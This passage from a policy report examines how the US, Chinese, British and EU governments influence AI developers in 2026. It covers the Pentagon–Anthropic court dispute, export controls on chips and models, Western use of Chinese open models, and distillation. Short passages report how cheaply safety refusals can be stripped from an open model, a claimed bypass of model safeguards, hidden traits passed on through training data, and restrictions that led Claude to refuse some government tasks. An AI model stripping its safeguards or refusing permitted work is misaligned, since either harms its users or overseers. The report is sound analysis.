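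The state has so far intervened least in what private labs train. Its 5 per cent stake in DeepSeek doesn't give it the power to decide this, and the filing rules apply only before a public launch. To require approval for each round of self-training, Beijing would need a new rule and inspectors who understood the labs' work. The rule could come quickly. The State Council published its regulation on exit bans in July, and it was in force by mid-September. Finding inspectors would probably take longer, since the labs are competing for the same people.

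## How far Western governments control AI developers

The American government has most of the powers over AI developers that Beijing has, but it uses them in different proportions. It deals with American labs mainly as a customer and through national-security law. It has no routine control over which models they release, although in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models within hours. Britain and the European Union have less power, partly because the leading labs or their parent companies are American.

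### American money, tests and rules

The US government influences American AI labs mostly through what it buys and the conditions it attaches. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists a July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", among Trump's earlier measures. The order sets conditions on the political slant of models that federal agencies buy, whereas China's content rules cover every public chatbot.

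Private companies pay for most American data centres. The government can speed up or slow down construction through permits and access to federal land, but a lab that annoys officials can still buy chips and electricity from private sellers. The US government therefore has less leverage over domestic compute than the Chinese government gets from subsidising compute in China.

Testing before release depends on agreements with the developers. Doolpa (2026), a technology site, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. The labs provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the models can do.

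Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026) adds a procedure for models that are good at hacking. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of classified tests. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under the order, nothing in the section on this procedure authorises mandatory licensing.

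The technology industry seems to have influenced this order considerably. Trump put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but both drafts ruled that out, according to Tech Policy Press.

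Officials completed the detailed framework in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies at a White House meeting then agreed to it. The government does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller labs are unhappy about this. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the order sets up a substantial review process even though it is formally voluntary. A later government could make the existing process compulsory.

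On 29 September, Trump and a group of company leaders signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews. Trump says the companies will "self-police" AI development (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Binding rules specific to frontier models come mostly from US states. The law firm Pillsbury cites California and New York, and also describes a draft federal bill that would suspend some state AI laws.

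| American measure | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | 2024 to May 2026 | No |
| Executive order on frontier models | 2 June 2026 | Not on developers |
| Export licence for two Anthropic models | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Yes, while it lasted |
| Framework for government review | August 2026 | No |
| Accord with company leaders | 29 September 2026 | No, by Trump's account of it as self-policing |
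| California and New York laws | Passed by mid-2026 | Yes, for the developers they cover |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 18 September 2026 | Not unless Congress passes it |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | 23 September 2026 | Not unless Congress passes it |
| Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely | 19 November 2026 | Yes |

### The export licence of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Another company had claimed that it could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model. An administration official says in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that officials asked Anthropic to pause its latest releases, without success. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any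 foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States.

The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the letter the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The order of 2 June did not prevent it, because the order's licensing clause limits only what the section containing it authorises.

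The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said the technique it was shown had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later it lifted the restriction on both models. DW reports that in return Anthropic promised to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the authorities. According to Fortune, Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The reported terms concern security, and none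 specifies what Anthropic must train.

This intervention, in a country with no general licensing of AI models, was faster and more forceful than any on the public record against DeepSeek or Z.ai. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a law that set out a transparent and fair process for blocking unsafe releases.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

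The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's court dispute with the Pentagon began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

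On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

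Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the contract and said they were "very close here".

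Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic was a much larger threat to the company than the loss of its contract, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government did not rebut this.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. A judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended one designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that the harm to Anthropic was financial and "relatively contained", while the Pentagon needed AI during an active military conflict.

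| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures under challenge | Trump's and Hegseth's orders | None |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
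| Next step | Government appeal expected | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given it a fair chance to respond. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to order a general boycott. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it can't see, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has it, and the government backed away from Michael's argument.

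The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to what Anthropic does before delivery. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that the company trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

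Lin read some of the same events differently. The refusals she describes happened at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Her account of these details is fuller and makes the Pentagon's fears look exaggerated. The wording of the two laws probably also matters, because "any person" can include a company that means no harm.

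The two courts' main factual findings are compatible. Anthropic can't control a copy of Claude after delivering it, but its training choices affect how that copy behaves. This lasting influence supports the unstated premise of Goertzel's 2020 argument, that the organisations building AGI are the ones that shape it. It also helps explain why a government might distrust a developer it can't command.

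On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

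The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Rehearings are usually unlikely, but these cases, though few, make one more plausible here.

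### How much power the government had over an unwilling lab

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those that contractors supply. Under Lin's ruling, it can't make contractors boycott Anthropic, and other agencies can't cut the company off on Trump's orders. Neither court required the government to buy Claude, and Anthropic had not asked for that. At the hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply choose another product, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

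The Pentagon could choose other products, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. A government that can turn to a rival has little need to seize a lab, and it can reward the companies that accept its terms. Anthropic's strength was the quality of its models. By April the NSA and NASA were reportedly deploying its Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Anthropic even though the Pentagon had blacklisted it.

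If one lab built an AGI that no rival could match, it could refuse more government demands because officials would have no comparable alternative. But officials would also have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether it can force a developer to remove limits from its model. A president who acted without authority from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Lin cited that case but rejected Anthropic's claim based on it.

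The courts protected Anthropic, but slowly. Agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order, and Lin's first injunction came 27 days later. The export restriction in June lasted only 18 days. A government can therefore do a lot to a lab before a judge rules, and a lab may prefer to settle. Still, Anthropic publicly defied the Pentagon, sued it, won one case and kept operating, which a Chinese lab could hardly do.

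### Acting on Chinese labs through chips

Washington also acts on Chinese AGI developers, mainly through the supply of chips. The Commerce Department's rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more requires a licence for China:

- Nvidia H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, well above the limit
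- Nvidia H20, designed for China: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400, below it

The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by ordering from Taiwan. Other rules restrict the machines needed to make advanced chips, which limits what Huawei can produce. The government can also tighten or loosen the controls. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China despite the chip's low score, then allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

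A Chinese lab could get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). The rule makes data centre owners and their suppliers responsible for knowing who the customers are.

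The effect could be large. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies a current gap of about six months. If leading models' time horizons double every four months, they grow 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times in an extra six months. Moonshot would have to make up that difference with each release to keep its place. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and Chinese companies have repeatedly obtained chips that the rules were meant to deny them.

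The main objection to the controls is that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. A lab that can't get Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money, experience and customers who adapt their software to its products. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in 2025 partly for this reason. Some evidence supports his view. DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Serving users is easier than training a frontier model, but doing it on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for training.

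On the other hand, Beijing set up its Big Fund for domestic chipmaking in 2014, eight years before Washington introduced these controls. Some of the money going to Huawei would therefore have gone there anyway. Customers alone also can't make up for a lack of chipmaking machines, which is one reason Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia.

Both effects are probably real, but the controls reduce Chinese labs' compute immediately, while a self-sufficient chip industry takes many years to build. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the period Goertzel forecasts, the controls will have mainly helped the West, but if it takes until the late 2030s, they may have helped to create a Chinese supply chain that Washington has no hold over. Even before then, each success for Huawei makes the next American restriction less effective.

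### Britain and the European Union

Britain lost control of DeepMind when Google bought it in 2014, but the government can now block such sales. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review purchases of AI companies and stop those that threaten national security, whether the buyer is Chinese or American. The Act covers only deals completed since November 2020, so it can't undo Google's purchase. Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London and has signed its memorandum with Britain, but it has also agreed to testing by an American government body.

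Britain's AI Security Institute is skilled and has access to frontier models, but that access depends on cooperation. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But days after the launch, the US government barred foreigners from the model, including the British, treating its closest ally much as it treated China.

The European Union hosts few frontier labs, the best known being Mistral in Paris, but its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. A developer must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide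 turnover for breaking these rules, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

On paper, the EU's AI Act is more binding than anything the American federal government requires of developers in general. It applies equally to Alibaba and OpenAI if they offer their models in Europe. But a company can keep a model out of the EU and still develop it elsewhere, so the Act has more influence on how companies document and release models than on whether they build them. It also exempts AI used only for military purposes. Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same shape in Europe. The EU also has no army of its own that could blacklist a supplier.

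An American order can limit what Europeans can use, and a European rule can impose costs on American labs. Adding these powers together as "Western control" in a comparison with China would count some of them twice and ignore that they sometimes conflict.

### Proposals for a government AGI programme

Some Americans want their government to do more than regulate AI developers or buy from them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It proposed long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies rather than nationalising them. A few months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some kind of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that private labs could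 protect AGI from foreign spies.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would notice a project of that size and might sabotage it or start its own. The closest program Washington has announced is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which connects the Energy Department's computers and scientific data with AI. The White House compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to speed up science.

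None of the American measures of 2026 in the table above would create an AGI programme. One of the bills would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, as described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Trump has resisted strict rules because he does not want to give up the lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 29 September he ordered a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", in what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "the Era of Super Intelligence", but he left AI development to the companies.

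A state programme would give officials a say in training, which their current contracts, licences and testing agreements barely cover. But it would need the researchers who now work in private labs, and some of them have sided against the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

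## How open models and copying carry influence between China and the West

Governments have little control over a model once its developer has published it, because anyone with a copy can keep running and changing it. Research papers and chatbots' answers cross borders almost as easily. In 2020 the Nanograte poster expected China to wait and take somebody else's AGI. Both sides now take from each other, with Chinese labs training on the answers of American models and American companies building products on Chinese models.

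### How widely the West uses Chinese open models

Most of the figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there from November 2023. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

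In these figures, a download is any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a large model once and runs it for millions of customers adds one. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far behind the frontier. Lambert and Brand also compared models of similar size, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek's V3.2 did much worse than the norm.

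Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads from its site at 41 per cent, counting every kind of model, not just language models.

Derivatives, which are models made by modifying another model, are a better sign that people are using the original. Lambert and Brand identified them from the label that developers attach to name the original. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a count of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 per cent built on Chinese models, up from 22 per cent in 2025. The Chinese state owns *Global Times*, the newspaper that published the article, but the count comes from a South Korean think tank.

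Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives by the newest count, from Hugging Face's autumn report (凤凰网科技, *Hugging Face最新报告*, 2026). Alibaba's own team claims more than 300,000 (Zhang, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, 2026). Many derivatives are minor. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (腾讯科技, 2026) reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 built on Chinese ones. But that majority includes models that someone had only compressed or converted to run on a different chip.

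Two other sources show what people run or pay for. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many models and records how much text each one handles. Quartz (2026) used OpenRouter's data to estimate the share of American companies' traffic that goes to Chinese models, which cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. Ramp, which handles business spending, counts the customers that pay platforms for access to open models, and Fortune (2026) reports that this group is growing slowly.

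| What was counted | When | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| New derivatives of leading open models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| American companies' traffic on OpenRouter | Weekly, February to early July 2026 | Over 30%, peak 46% | Quartz |
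| AI-buying businesses that pay for open-model platforms | July 2026 | At most 6.1%, since it includes Western open models | Fortune |

OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around for models, so its figure probably overstates how much American business relies on Chinese AI. Ramp's figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, because they pay no platform. It also counts each firm once, however much it uses. Actual reliance is probably somewhere between the two figures, and most American spending still goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

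For AGI, use in research may matter more than use in business. 凤凰网科技 also reports that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it, which a closed model doesn't allow. Qwen is the most common starting point for derivatives, so a good deal of Western academic AI research probably now depends on a Chinese company's model.

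### The House report and the fear of dependence

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report with the most detailed evidence about American companies. They want the government to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. In their press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

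Their investigators examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

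The chairmen argue in their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that Beijing wants lasting dependence. They cite the State Council's open-source aims and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting its best models. They compare this to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove.

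The researchers' phrase is evidence that some people in the Chinese state system think of open models this way, but not that they decide what Alibaba releases. The companies' answers also make their dependence look limited. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later ones, so Beijing can't switch off the copy that Airbnb runs.

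The chairmen's stronger point is that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because anyone can rename it and build it into another product. Composer 2 supports this point. But a buyer may still find a model easy to replace without knowing where it came from.

Western companies could come to depend on future Chinese releases. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so users would soon miss new Chinese models if China stopped publishing them. This quick turnover would also help users switch to Western models if good ones existed. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open model came tenth in the ranking the chairmen used, behind six Chinese ones. But Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta and Nvidia have all released popular open models this autumn, so the West's weakness in open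 models may not last.

Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to release open models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reports that leading Chinese companies came to see openness as part of their long-term competitive strategy. A free model can win customers for Alibaba's cloud business, and it brings a start-up attention that it could not afford to buy. USCC describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. That loop is weaker when a user like Airbnb sends the developer neither money nor data. Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether these strategies will pay in the long run. Much of the income may go to other companies, because an American cloud company can serve a Chinese model on American chips, as Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* notes.

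The state's and the companies' motives are compatible, because Beijing can encourage what the companies would do anyway. Their influence over AGI depends less on those motives than on what each can do after a model is released. Chinese labs have gained a lot of influence over which models developers start from, but the Chinese government has gained very little power over what those developers do next.

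### Chinese methods in Western models

Labs also learn from each other's papers. DeepSeek has published two techniques that Western developers have openly adopted. One is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind R1 that compares each answer with the group's average. Its researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024. A small example shows the arithmetic:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same problem.
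2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.
4. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers, with a limit on how far the model can change in one step.

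If six of the eight answers had been correct, each correct one would have received only 0.58, so a rare success on a hard problem gets more weight. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

Mistral used GRPO in 2025 to train Magistral, its first reasoning model, with several changes, including discarding groups in which every answer earned the same reward. Microsoft used GRPO for one of its small Phi-4 reasoning models, and Nvidia used it to train reasoning versions of Meta's Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know whether they use it. GRPO itself builds on Western work, since it simplifies a method that OpenAI published in 2017.

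DeepSeek's other technique saves memory. A language model looks back at all the earlier text whenever it writes a new word. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier word: a key, which helps it judge how relevant the word is, and a value, which holds the information the word contributes. It does so separately for many "heads", each of which looks for something different. With the standard method, DeepSeek's V3 would have to store 128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 32,768 numbers per word in each of its layers. (Strictly, models work with pieces of words.)

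For each word, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into 512 shared numbers, which it expands when needed, and adds 64 for the word's position. The total of 576 is about 57 times fewer than if each head stored its own keys and values. But many Western models already used a method from Google in which heads share keys and values. With eight shared sets, a model of this shape would store 2,048 numbers, so DeepSeek's advantage over that method is nearer 3.6 times. This still lets a chip handle longer texts or more users, which helps a lab with too few chips. Mistral adopted the technique in Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, loads Mistral Large 3 with code written for DeepSeek's V3.

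Both techniques now help to determine what Western developers can afford to build, though neither is a new route to AGI. Chinese models can also affect what researchers believe. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues in the United States used GRPO to train a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for American models. Qwen seems to have learned useful behaviors in its earlier training that almost any reinforcement brought out. Researchers who had tested their ideas only on Qwen could easily have mistaken this effect for a general finding about how to train reasoning.

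### Distillation of American models

American models influence Chinese ones mainly through distillation. A lab sends a stronger model many questions, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to produce the rest. When DeepSeek released R1, it also used this method to train a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. The Qwen model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead gave the same starting model a long course of reinforcement learning, which cost more, it solved 47 per cent.

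DeepSeek was copying its own model in that experiment. On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. IANS reports that the companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' answers.

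The White House had made a similar accusation in April, and Chinese officials reportedly answered in talks in July that distillation is a standard technique. Labs everywhere do distil their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, and the Chinese answer doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation has helped China catch up. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The House chairmen say much of China's apparent progress depends on it. American officials have a reason to emphasise theft, which people close to the developers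 have a reason to play down.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax did not have the best models of the three despite having the most exchanges, which is weak evidence that copying Claude was not the main source of the labs' ability. The evidence is weak because Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and a small number of well-chosen answers can improve a model a lot.

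The official's claim probably goes too far. A lab still needs a capable model of its own before it can learn much from another model's answers, and DeepSeek did not get its memory-saving design that way. Distillation probably explains more of the progress in skills that labs add late in training, such as programming and step-by-step reasoning. If American companies block distillation, the Chinese lag should grow. The chip rule of November 2026 could also increase the lag, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

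Some of the transfer is ordinary trade. The House report cites a *Forbes* estimate that American companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs.

### What a copy inherits, including its politics

Someone who modifies a downloaded model starts with all its parameters and keeps any habits that further training doesn't change. A lab that distils a model normally gets only what appears in that model's answers, which can include mistakes and mannerisms as well as skills.

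A model can pass a trait to another model through training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model was made to like owls and then wrote lists of numbers. After another copy of the original model was trained on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect did not appear when the two models were built on different base models. A Chinese lab that trains its own model on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden traits in this way, but the many Qwen derivatives that share a base model could pass such traits to one another.

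Both open models and copying can spread political slant. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Through this distillation, the American model had picked up Chinese censorship, and on some sensitive subjects it skipped its usual reasoning and gave answers in line with the Party's position.

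Perplexity had retrained that model too, as part of its R1 1776 project. Rager's team found that the full version resisted censorship, but some of the Party-line refusals returned in a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely. The retraining had apparently suppressed the behavior without removing it. Companies routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, so a company that tests only the full version could miss the remaining censorship.

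Removing such behaviour need not cost much. According to the House report, someone could cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest open model refuses dangerous requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. Political refusals may be harder to find than these safety refusals, but both come from training that a later user can change. However, a company that adapts Qwen for customer support has little reason to correct its account of Tiananmen Square, so any slant probably stays in the model, and customers are unlikely to notice it.

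## How influence over AGI research can be measured

A customer-support assistant that gives a slanted account of Tiananmen Square is an example of Chinese influence on AI, but probably a small one. Comparing it with a chip ban or a lead in research requires a definition of influence. One workable definition is that a government influences AGI to the extent that the AGI would turn out differently if the government wanted something else. By this definition, a Chinese lab's success adds nothing to Beijing's influence if the lab would have built the same system whatever Beijing wanted.

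Researchers estimate influence over AGI research by counting papers, chips and models, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had wanted something different. These counts are good evidence of where AGI work happens but weaker evidence of who directs it.

### Organisations, papers and researchers

A simple count of organisations can mislead badly, as the 2020 survey showed. Counting important models works better. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI picks by hand for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates. It counts 50 models from American organisations in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones, while the web version of the chapter gives 59 and 35. The ratio is about 1.7 either way, so it seems more reliable than the totals. But the list also includes 11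 models from Alibaba and only seven from Anthropic, though few people would conclude that Alibaba did more to advance the frontier that year.

Bibliometric comparisons favour China on volume, while the United States keeps a shrinking lead in the most-cited work.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 | 33 | 64 |
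| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Authors at the NeurIPS conference, 2025, by country of work | 41% | 34% |

The data in every row but the last come from Stanford HAI. Its researchers counted papers using OpenAlex, an open research database, and a program that classifies computer-science papers by details such as their titles and abstracts. They included only papers in English, which leaves out much Chinese work, and counted a paper with authors in both countries once for each. OpenAlex had no country for 39 per cent of the 2024 papers. If those papers were distributed among countries like the rest, the true shares would be about 29 per cent for China and 12 per cent for the United States. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, but the number of papers without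 a country jumped that year, so missing data may explain part of the fall.

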